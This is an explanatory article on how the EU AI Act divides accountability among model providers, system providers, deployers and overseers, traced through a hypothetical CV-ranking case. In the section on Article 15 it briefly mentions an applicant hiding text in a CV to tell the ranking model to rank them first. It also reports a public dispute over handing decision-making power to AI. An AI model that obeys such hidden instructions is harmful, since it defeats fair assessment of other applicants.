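# Accountability for AI decisions under the EU AI Act: how responsibility is divided between developers, deployers and the people who set goals

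## What is the EU AI Act, and what does accountability for an AI decision mean?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. As a regulation, it binds people and companies in every member state directly, though each state still has to add its own rules on penalties. The Act's rules start in stages, and in July 2026 the legislators changed the schedule, and much else, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, or the Omnibus.

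The Act applies beyond the EU's borders. Article 2 covers anyone who markets an AI system in the EU, wherever they are based. It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign companies whose systems produce output for use there. It excludes military and national security uses, AI developed solely for scientific research, and people who use AI privately. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the article with the latest changes marked.

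The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page that sets out the Act's definitions, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The legislators therefore accepted that software can produce a decision, but every role in Article 3 that carries duties belongs to a person, a company or a public body. An AI system has no legal standing under the Act, so someone else has to answer for its decisions. Usually several organisations have contributed to the result.

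In a hypothetical hiring decision, Company M trains a general-purpose model, which can perform many different tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. Company S uses M's model to build a system that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and sells the system under its own name. Employer E buys the system to fill a vacancy and assigns recruiter R to watch it and override it where needed. The system puts applicant A near the bottom of the list. R lets the ranking stand, and E rejects A.

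### Responsibility, accountability, compliance and liability

Suppose A was the best candidate and the ranking was wrong. The question "Who has to answer for that?" can mean at least four things.

R's job was to check the ranking, and R let it through, so R bears some *responsibility* in the ordinary sense that R contributed to the outcome and can reasonably be blamed for it. *Accountability* is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. R might feel responsible without owing anyone an explanation. E is accountable to a public authority if the authority can demand that E explain how it used the ranking, and can order changes when the explanation is poor.

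*Legal compliance* means following the rules that apply. S will have to draw up technical documentation for its system, and once the documentation meets the requirements, S has complied with that duty, whatever happens to A. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm. If a court orders E to pay A for lost wages, E is liable.

Breaches and wrong results often occur separately. S can meet every requirement and the system can still rank A wrongly, because the requirements lower the risk of error but don't guarantee any particular result. S could also neglect its documentation for a system that ranks everyone fairly, and an authority could then act against S even though nobody had a loss to claim for.

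The Act contains little about what accountability means. *Recital 27*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, lists accountability last among seven non-binding principles that an expert group drew up for the Commission in 2019, and explains only the other six. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles.) None of the 68 definitions in the original version of Article 3 covers accountability, responsibility or liability.

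Readers therefore have to infer accountability from the Act's duties and powers. The clearest example is Article 75a, which the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added. It lets the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models and some of the systems built on them, order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it. Orders and fines can follow. This power has all the parts of accountability in the strict sense: an explanation, a body entitled to it, and consequences.

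### A product safety law, mostly

The Act takes its method and much of its vocabulary ("placing on the market", "conformity assessment", "CE marking", "market surveillance") from the law that governs goods such as lifts and medical devices. A company states what its system is for, and that use largely determines how much risk the law assigns to the system. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, the company must meet technical and organisational requirements and demonstrate in a conformity assessment that it has done so. Afterwards it must monitor the system in use, and authorities can order it to fix the system or take it off the market.

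Most of the duties thus depend on an organisation's role and the level of risk, and much less on whether anyone has suffered harm. A breach leads to orders and fines. The fines go to public funds (the EU budget, for those the AI Office imposes on operators of AI systems), so A receives nothing from them. Article 1 lists what the Act lays down, from prohibitions to rules on enforcement, and the list does not include compensation. To seek compensation, A has to use other law. Under Article 2, data protection, consumer protection and product safety law continue to apply alongside the Act.

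Product safety law is a slightly odd tool for hiring. A faulty lift injures people, and an engineer can test its cable, whereas a faulty ranking deprives someone of a chance at a job, perhaps because of their sex or ethnic origin, and often without their ever finding out. The legislators widened the method to cover this kind of harm. Article 1 names fundamental rights alongside health and safety, and the definition of a "serious incident" in Article 3 covers breaches of the EU law that protects those rights as well as deaths and damaged property. In recital 37 of the Omnibus, the European Union counts bias and unpredictable model behaviour among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. It is less clear how well a pre-sale assessment can establish that a ranking is fair, because "fair" has several competing meanings and a system can behave differently on each employer's applicants.

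### Who holds which role

| Party | What they do | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Company M | Trains the general-purpose model and offers it on the EU market | Provider of a general-purpose model |
| Company S | Builds the CV-ranking system on M's model and sells it under its own name | Provider of a high-risk system |
| Employer E | Uses the system to fill a vacancy | Deployer |
| Recruiter R | Watches the system for E and can override or stop it | Overseer |
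| Applicant A | Applies, and E uses the system's output about A | Affected person |

A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and then markets it or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. M and S are both providers, but they have different duties because they provide different things. Article 3 also calls S a "downstream provider" because it integrates a model into a system.

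A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. R is not a deployer, even if R uses the system all day, because R does so under E's authority.

*Overseer* is a convenient name for the person a deployer assigns to watch a high-risk system and, where needed, override or stop it. Article 3 does not define the word. It also does not define *affected person*, which is more surprising because Article 2 expressly extends the Act to "affected persons that are located in the Union". The term most naturally means someone who is the subject of an AI system's output that an organisation uses, or who is harmed by that use.

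The missing definitions affect who can be fined. Article 3 uses "operator" to cover providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives, and the Omnibus ties national penalty rules to infringements by operators. M, S and E are operators but R is not, so a fine under those rules would normally fall on E even if R approved the ranking without properly checking it. E might discipline R, but employment law would govern that.

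*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies six main categories of actor in Article 3. Importers and authorised representatives are involved when a provider is outside the EU, so the hiring example, in which every company is inside the EU, doesn't need them. An organisation can also hold two roles. If E's own engineers had built the ranking system for E's use, E would be both provider and deployer, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use.

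### The risk categories

Article 3 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sorts AI systems into four levels of risk.

The top risk tier consists of nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The Omnibus added the ninth, which concerns AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

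A system can fall into the next class, high-risk, in two ways. The first is through Annex I, a list of EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. The second is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as scoring exams, assessing creditworthiness and managing workers. The Commission explicitly names CV-sorting software for recruitment, so S's system is high-risk under Annex III. A provider may conclude that a system in one of the listed areas poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, but it must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database. S has not tried to exclude its system on these grounds.

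The Commission calls the next level down limited risk, and the main duties there concern transparency. Smuha's *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introductory note to the Act, gives as examples chatbots, which people may mistake for human beings, and synthetic images, audio and text, which need a mark showing their artificial origin. The transparency duties apply whatever a system's risk class, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), so a high-risk system with a chat window can have both high-risk and transparency duties. All other systems count as minimal risk, and the Act hardly regulates them.

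General-purpose models do not fit on this scale because they have no single use to classify. The Commission's first draft had no chapter on them; Parliament and the Council added one. The Act regulates systems by risk and models by capability, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. Duties are heavier for the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. M's duties therefore depend on what its model can do, and S's on what its system is for. If S had used the same model to sort spam, it would have had almost no duties under the Act.

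### What applies now, and what starts later

The rules for Annex III systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them by sixteen months and delayed the Annex I rules by a year.

The European Union's reasons, given in recital 40, were that the technical standards and the national authorities were late. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and then an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

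*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the Omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly give the EU more time. That seems about right for what S will eventually have to do, since the core requirements remain largely intact. But the changes also leave someone in A's position without those requirements for sixteen months, which is more than a cosmetic effect.

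The dates below follow the Omnibus, the Parliament's briefing and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duty, first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; rules on governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | General start date: transparency duties, and enforcement of the rules already in application |
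| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I |

If E had rejected A in early December 2026, the Act would have covered the episode only in part. M would already have had its duties as a model provider. The prohibitions would have applied to S and E, and both would have had to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. But S would not yet have had to meet the high-risk requirements, and E could have left R's position unfilled without breaching the Act's rules on oversight.

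Some high-risk systems will remain outside the rules even after 2 December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the rules apply to a system that was already on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under Recital 39 of the Omnibus, the relevant date is when the first unit went on the market. If S lawfully sells one copy in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, it can therefore keep selling copies for years without having to meet the rules. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption is temporary, and providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

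M may well replace the model underneath S's system every few months. Neither the article nor the recital specifies whether a new model would be a significant change in the system's design or would leave the design "unchanged". In the hiring example, S first sells the system after 2 December 2027, so the high-risk rules apply to it from the first copy.

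## Who sets an AI system's goals in the eyes of the law?

Suppose S's system ranks applicants by how long they are likely to stay in the job, and places A near the bottom because A's CV shows a two-year break. A person may or may not have chosen that goal. European politicians have insisted for about a decade that people must set the goals of AI systems and answer for the results. But the Act has no role called "goal-setter", and most of the texts that state the principle explicitly are not legally binding.

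### Electronic persons

The European Parliament made an early attempt to settle who is responsible for autonomous machines in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution that asked the Commission to propose a law on liability for robots. Parliament explained in the recitals that the existing rules worked when someone could trace a robot's harmful act to a particular person, such as the manufacturer or the owner, who could have foreseen and avoided it. But a robot that learns from its own experience may do things nobody foresaw, and Parliament feared that the rules would then fail to identify anyone who had to pay.

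Paragraph 59 listed six options for the Commission to study. Most involved compulsory insurance, as for cars, or compensation funds, with limited liability for the manufacturers and owners who paid in. The sixth was "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run", under which the most sophisticated robots would become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused.

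The press was already focused on robot personhood when a committee voted on the draft. Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) called this a great shame, because the more important proposal was a code of ethical conduct for the people who design robots. The resolution was fairly cautious about electronic persons. Paragraph 56 says that, at least for the time being, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". It also ties a person's liability to how much instruction they gave the robot and how autonomous it was, so a longer training means more responsibility for the trainer. This comes close to making people liable for the goals they set, which the AI Act never does.

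Company law offers a respectable model for the idea. A company isn't a human being either, but it can own property, sign contracts and be held liable in court, so its creditors can sue it instead of hundreds of shareholders. If S's ranking system were an electronic person, A could sue it without first working out whether M, S or E had caused the mistake.

But a ranking system owns nothing, so A could recover only money that somebody had given it, and S would have every reason to give it as little as the law allowed. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017) that people could use artificial legal persons as shields against their own liability. More than 150 experts also objected, in an open letter to the Commission in 2018, that a company's legal personality works because human beings stand behind the company and direct it. In 2019 the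 Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies pointed out that an electronic person with its own fund would in effect cap what victims could recover. Compulsory insurance, which was already on Parliament's list, would provide compensation without creating a new legal person.

Parliament gave up the idea of legal personality for AI systems in October 2020. In a resolution on civil liability for AI, it said this was unnecessary because the harm these systems cause is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. The Commission never proposed electronic persons. It proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but later withdrew it. According to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, the Commission was still defending the withdrawal in October 2026 after members of Parliament called for the directive's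 revival.

### Guidelines, resolutions and speeches

Once legal personhood for robots was no longer under consideration, the emphasis moved to human control. In April 2019 the 52 experts who developed the seven principles in recital 27 published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. They describe one kind of oversight, "human-in-command", in which people can decide when and how to use a system, or whether to use it at all. Under the guidelines, which are voluntary, anyone who trades one value off against another, such as accuracy against fairness, should also be accountable for that trade-off.

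Under recital 27, human agency and oversight means developing and using AI as a tool that serves people and that people can properly control. In June 2023, Parliament proposed an Article 4a that would have required every operator to make its best efforts to follow six of the principles, all except accountability. The final Act has no such article. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a recital has no binding force of its own. Recital 27 can therefore help a court interpret an unclear article, but A cannot accuse S of breaching it.

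Parliament returned to the principle in a resolution on AI in the EU's institutions and democratic processes. It adopted the resolution on 12 November 2026 by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). Members accepted that AI can help prepare, simplify and evaluate EU law. But they said it must not lead to purely automated political decisions and "must never replace human political responsibility", in the words of EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026). This restriction concerns political decisions and has little bearing on a private employer choosing between applicants. The resolution is also non-binding, according to Haberler's *Avrupa Parlamentosu yapay zekada insan denetimi çağrısını 405 oyla kabul etti* (2026).

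Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, had recently applied the same idea to members' own work. She told them that AI could help them draft amendments, but that they had to remain personally responsible for every legislative decision (Kitson, 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*). The principle is easy to apply to legislation, because a member who votes for an AI-drafted amendment has plainly made a decision, and voters can remove that member at the next election. R only left a ranking unchanged, which is much harder to classify.

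The Commission has taken a similar line. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported on a speech that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology policy, gave in Dublin on 14 October. The speech is not legally binding, but Virkkunen said in it that the AI Office had begun to send model providers formal requests for information on matters such as security and external evaluation. Providers must answer these requests or risk a fine. The AI Office's power to send them comes from the Act's rules on general-purpose models and does not depend on political statements about human direction.

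A month later, two bodies that advise the Commission, one on science and one on ethics, issued a joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism). The statement, which does not bind the Commission, recommends letting low-risk uses of AI proceed faster and strengthening testing and human oversight for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse.

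Only the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty, goes further. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, with more member states. Article 9 of the convention requires the parties to ensure accountability and responsibility for the damage AI does to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Parliament consented, by 455 votes to 101, to the EU concluding the convention (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). When the EU concludes a treaty, the treaty binds the EU's institutions and member states, but they choose how to carry it out. Article 9 by itself gives E no duty towards A.

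### Objectives, purposes and uses

The principle could still be implicit in the Act. Four phrases in Article 3 concern what a system is for or what someone does with it, and they reflect different people's choices.

| Phrase in Article 3 | What it covers | Whose choice it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| "Explicit or implicit objectives" (point 1) | What the system works towards when it generates an output | Unspecified |
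| "Intended purpose" (point 12) | The use the provider specifies, with its context and conditions | The provider's |
| "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" (point 13) | Use outside that purpose which predictable human behaviour, or interaction with other systems, may bring about | Usually the user's, but one the provider should expect |
| Use "under its authority" (point 4) | An organisation's use of the system | The deployer's |

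The Act's closest term to "goals" is "objectives". Under the definition in Article 3(1), an AI system works "for explicit or implicit objectives". The definition does not specify who sets them, and it allows for objectives that nobody set. According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition, a developer encodes an explicit objective directly, for example as a quantity for the system to maximise. An implicit objective may come from the training data, and people can only deduce it from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. Under Recital 12, a system's objectives may also differ from its intended purpose.

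By contrast, the provider always sets a system's intended purpose by specifying its use in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If S's manual restricts the product to office jobs while its brochure recommends it for hiring pilots, S can't simply disown the brochure. Since a system's risk class depends largely on its purpose, a provider might be tempted to describe that purpose as narrowly as possible.

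The concept of foreseeable misuse makes this less attractive. From 2 December 2027, S will have to assess the risks of such misuse together with the risks of the intended use. Misuse includes well-meant use for something the provider didn't have in mind. For example, E might run its existing employees' CVs through the system to decide whom to lay off, or connect the system to another program that rejects the bottom half automatically. S intended neither, but a company that sells ranking software to large employers could hardly claim that these uses were unforeseeable. How much S has to foresee is less certain. A use that seemed far-fetched at launch is presumably foreseeable once S has heard of two customers doing it.

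S's duty to anticipate E's conduct does not excuse E. A deployer that changes a system's purpose can take over the provider's duties.

The Act does not define "authority", but it most naturally means that E controls whether its staff use the system, for which vacancies, and what they do with the results. Outside private use, there should therefore always be someone who decided to use the system, though that person may not know what it is optimising.

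### Who chose "rank by likely retention"?

The answer depends on facts that A would find hard to discover. Perhaps S's engineers had records of past hires, needed something to predict, and chose "still employed after two years" because it was easy to measure. Retention is then an explicit objective with a known author, even if S's stated purpose is only "to rank applicants by suitability". Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation of a high-risk system to state what the system is designed to optimise for. S will therefore have to record its choice of retention, though the record will be read by an authority, not by A.

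E may instead have chosen the criterion, for example, if S's product has a menu offering retention, expected performance and speed of hiring, and a manager at E clicks on retention. This is normal use within the intended purpose and under E's authority, and the Act does not specifically require a private employer to defend its choice of criterion. But under equality law, if ranking by retention puts women at a particular disadvantage because more of them have taken career breaks, E may have to show that the criterion is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving a legitimate aim.

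It is also possible that nobody chose retention as a goal. S might train the system on recruiters' past ratings of the people they hired. If the recruiters tended, without thinking much about it, to give better ratings to those who stayed, the system would learn to prefer similar CVs. M's model may also have linked career breaks with short stays. Retention is then at most an implicit objective, and S can truthfully document, without mentioning retention, that it optimised for agreement with the recruiters' ratings. S chose the data and E chose the product, but neither decided that A's career break should count against A.

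Data protection law does have a role that depends on setting goals. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the "controller" is whoever determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. E would ordinarily be the controller for its own recruitment. But E's purpose in that sense is to fill a vacancy, and we can't infer anything about retention from that either.

The Act therefore contains roughly half of the principle. For every high-risk system, an identifiable person or organisation has duties, and a provider must have declared what the system is for. But no article requires a human to have chosen the objective the system actually pursues.

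### Is there a responsibility gap?

The European Commission, explaining why the Act is needed, says that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a particular decision, and that this causes difficulty in hiring, for example. Philosophers have asked the harder question of whether anyone is to blame in such cases if nobody chose the goal or could have predicted the result.

Political texts usually treat control as the basis for responsibility. In January 2021, for instance, the European Parliament called for people to have meaningful control over military AI "so they can assume responsibility and accountability for their use", according to the press release on its *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had already argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine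 does only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it. With an ordinary machine, someone usually meets these conditions, because the manufacturer specifies how it behaves and an operator who follows the manual can predict what it will do. But a learning machine can change its own rules while it works. The manufacturer then no longer knows them, and the operator can neither predict the machine's behaviour nor intervene effectively. Neither meets the conditions for responsibility, and since society is unlikely to give up such machines, some harm will occur for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

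Matthias's argument fits A's case less well because it has most force for machines that keep learning in use. S's system may learn only before release, in which case S can test it on thousands of invented CVs with and without career breaks. S may not have known about the bias, but that is a poor excuse when an afternoon's testing would have revealed it. The argument is stronger for faults that no reasonable test would have found, and for systems that change after every vacancy.

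Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci replied in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias had treated several problems as one. They blamed bad organisation and unclear law as well as learning machines. Matthias's problem is the *culpability gap*, in which nobody deserves blame for A's rejection because nobody intended it or could foresee it on these grounds. In a *moral accountability gap*, people lose the ability to understand and explain what they have done. R, for example, can't give a reason for the ranking to A or to R's own conscience. If E is a public authority, there may be a *public accountability gap*, because citizens can't get an account of how officials use their power. The *active responsibility gap* arises before any harm occurs, when engineers and managers don't know, or don't much care, that preventing it is their job.

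These gaps call for different remedies. A system that can show which features of a CV affected its score would help R explain the ranking, but it would not identify anyone to blame. Compensation without proof of fault would help A but would not narrow the culpability gap. Most of the Act's duties concern what people must do in advance, so they mainly address the lack of active responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour designing systems, and the organisations around them, for "meaningful human control". Under this approach, the system should respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person involved in designing or using it should understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for it.

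Some deny that there is any responsibility gap, because a machine does nothing until someone decides to use it. Parliament reasoned in much the same way in 2020. Deborah Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) argues that whether a gap appears depends on human choices, not on the technology's complexity, because people can decide who will answer for a machine. On this view, E accepted responsibility for the results when it knowingly bought a system whose rankings it couldn't fully predict, much as the owner of a large dog accepts responsibility for what the dog does.

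The dispute is largely about what E becomes responsible for by choosing to use the system. That choice seems clearly enough to make E the right party to answer A, since E rejected A, and it may also be a good enough reason to make E pay. But if E checked the supplier, followed the instructions and gave R time to do the job, it took a reasonable risk that turned out badly for A, and it is hard to call E culpable for that. Several parties also made choices. M chose to release a model, S chose to build on it and E chose to buy the result, so each can point to the other two.

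The no-gap argument also depends on people continuing to make such choices. In November 2026 the heads of AI companies argued in public over whether people always should. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and think that in many cases it should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported keeping people in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected as absurd the suggestion that he favoured giving up human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). Amodei distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. This distinction is harder to apply to S's system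 than to a car. Ranking CVs is a task, but if the training data also determine what counts as a good applicant, a question of policy is settled without anyone at E having discussed it.

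## What must the developer of a high-risk system answer for?

S will have to write down what it thinks makes a good applicant, even if nobody at E ever discusses it. From 2 December 2027, the provider of a high-risk system under Annex III must work out what could go wrong with it, test it, and keep most of the records for ten years. S must first decide whether its system is high-risk, because the Act leaves that classification to the provider.

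### How a system becomes high-risk

The Omnibus tightened the definition of "safety component", on which the Annex I route partly depends. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count. In a lift, a program that detects someone standing in the doorway would be a safety component, but one that shortens waiting times would not, unless its failure could hurt somebody. The Omnibus also removed machinery, such as industrial robots, from the Act's direct scope for most purposes. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

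Annex III is an exhaustive list of uses in eight areas, which the European Commission can amend. A system is covered if its provider intends it for one of those uses, even if nobody has used it yet. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to explain the classification with practical examples. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, and the consultation closed on 23 July. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but it does not appear to have done so by 6 December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them.

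Under the Commission's draft, R's involvement does not keep S's system out of the high-risk class, because a person who checks the rankings does not change what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider can't also use that oversight to avoid the classification.

A disclaimer may not protect the provider either. Suppose M advertises a general-purpose assistant for "all your office work" but excludes recruitment in the terms of service. Under the European Commission's draft, the assistant would still count as high-risk if M's overall presentation promotes uses like recruitment. The Commission would treat a system as intended for high-risk uses whenever its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. This stretches the definition of intended purpose, which depends on the use the provider specifies, and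 could make many ordinary chatbots high-risk. This part of the draft is perhaps the most likely to change.

### The exemption that providers apply themselves

The European Commission's page *Article 6* lists four conditions in paragraph 3 of the classification rules. A provider can exempt an Annex III system from the high-risk category if the system meets any one of them. The Commission's draft gives examples of what does and does not qualify.

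| Condition | Likely to qualify | Unlikely to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished text | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones, for a person to review | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
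| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

A provider that meets the conditions for exemption doesn't have to show separately that its system is harmless. But the Commission wants these conditions read narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. An exempt system must not materially influence the decision. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

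S can't use the exemption in any case, because it never applies to a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, which covers any automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Predicting how long A will stay in a job is profiling. A recruitment tool is also excluded if it profiles people other than applicants. One of the draft's examples is a tool that looks for inconsistencies in past recruitment decisions. It might otherwise qualify for the exemption, but it stays high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

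S would also gain nothing by splitting its product into separate programs for extracting text from CVs, scoring them and sorting the scores. If the parts together materially influence a decision about someone, the Commission would assess them as one system. It takes the same approach to AI agents made up of several linked components, though agents raise further problems.

A provider that relies on the exemption must show its documented reasons to a national authority on request. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration of exempt systems. The Omnibus kept this requirement, which the European Union calls "crucial" for public accountability in recital 22, but the entry no longer includes the summary of the provider's reasons or the list of countries where the system is on sale. The public can therefore find out which condition a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks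 it applies.

Experience in New York City gives some reason to distrust self-classification. Employers there must publish independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, but they decide for themselves whether a tool falls under the law. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They could not tell whether the others were breaking the law or had concluded that it didn't apply to them. The EU's documentation duty should make it easier to tell such cases apart, but a provider that believes its system is not on the Annex III list at all doesn't have to document or register anything.

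### What S has to do before selling its system

Under Article 9, the developer must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The developer must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It should remove or reduce these risks through design where that is technically feasible, control those it can't remove, and give deployers the information they need. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it set in advance, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

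S might write that ranking by retention could disadvantage people with career breaks, and state the largest difference in points it will accept between otherwise identical CVs. The Act doesn't set that limit. An authority may later argue that S's limit was far too generous, but they will be arguing about a decision that somebody at S made. If the file never mentions career breaks, S will have to explain why it overlooked such an obvious risk.

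Article 10 requires the training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. S has to record where the data came from and what it assumes they measure. If it trains on recruiters' past ratings, it has to state that it treats those ratings as a measure of suitability. Writing this assumption down makes it much easier to question. S must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

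Checking for ethnic bias may require data on ethnic origin, which the GDPR normally bars S from using. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, allows S to use such data if no other data, including synthetic data, would be adequate. S must restrict access to the data, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. S will know much less about the data used to train M's model, and will depend on what M agrees to tell it.

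All this goes into the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. The file also includes the main design choices, the reasons for them, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. S must complete the file before the system goes on the market and keep it for ten years afterwards. Small and mid-sized companies can use a simplified form.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically. S and E must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The design file may therefore still exist years after the record of what the system did with A's CV is gone. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so S has considerable freedom to decide which events a CV-ranking system should log. The log might show when the system ranked A but contain nothing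 that explains the result.

Under Article 13, S must give E instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. The instructions must also help E interpret the output. Disclosing the system's weaknesses protects S to some extent. If the instructions warn that the ranking is unreliable for people with career breaks and E rejects A because of that ranking, E will find it hard to claim that it did not know about the problem.

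Article 14 covers the design of the system as well as the conduct of the people who oversee it. S must enable R to understand the system's limits, interpret a ranking, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help R stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A numbered list with no reasons and no way to move A up would be hard to defend. How much people in R's position achieve with such controls is a separate question.

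Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, again without giving a figure. S should consider, for instance, that an applicant might hide text in a CV telling the model to rank them first. The accuracy figure in the manual also needs careful reading, because a system may be 90% accurate at predicting recruiters' ratings and still be poor at finding good employees.

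Article 17 requires a quality management system that covers these procedures. It must include "an accountability framework" that assigns responsibilities to managers and staff. Here the Act does use the word accountability, to refer to responsibilities within the company. An authority can find out whose job it was to test for bias, although the legal duty remains S's. The Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized companies, not just the smallest, simplify some elements of the system without lowering the level of protection.

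S then assesses whether the system conforms to the requirements, signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. S assumes responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration (Article 47). It must also register itself and the system in the EU database before the sale (Article 49).

### Monitoring, and who can use the records

S's duties continue after the sale. Article 72 requires S to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. If S finds that the system doesn't comply, Article 20 requires it to correct the fault, or withdraw, disable or recall the system, and to tell its customers. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

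Hiring is hard to monitor because E knows how long the people it hired stayed, but nobody will learn how long A would have stayed. If the system wrongly rejects everyone with a career break, the data on E's employees may still look excellent. S would need to keep running its own tests, because customer feedback alone is unlikely to reveal the fault.

In the table below, "authorities" means the national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the same records through these authorities when their work requires it.

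| Duty | Record it leaves | Who can use the record |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Risks, measures, thresholds and test results | Authorities |
| Data (10) | Data sets, their origin, bias checks | Authorities, including access to the data sets |
| Technical documentation (11) | The full design file | Authorities |
| Logging (12) | Event logs | S, E and authorities |
| Instructions (13) | The manual | E and authorities; the public, through the database |
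| Design for oversight (14) | Description of the controls and why S chose them | Authorities; E, through the manual |
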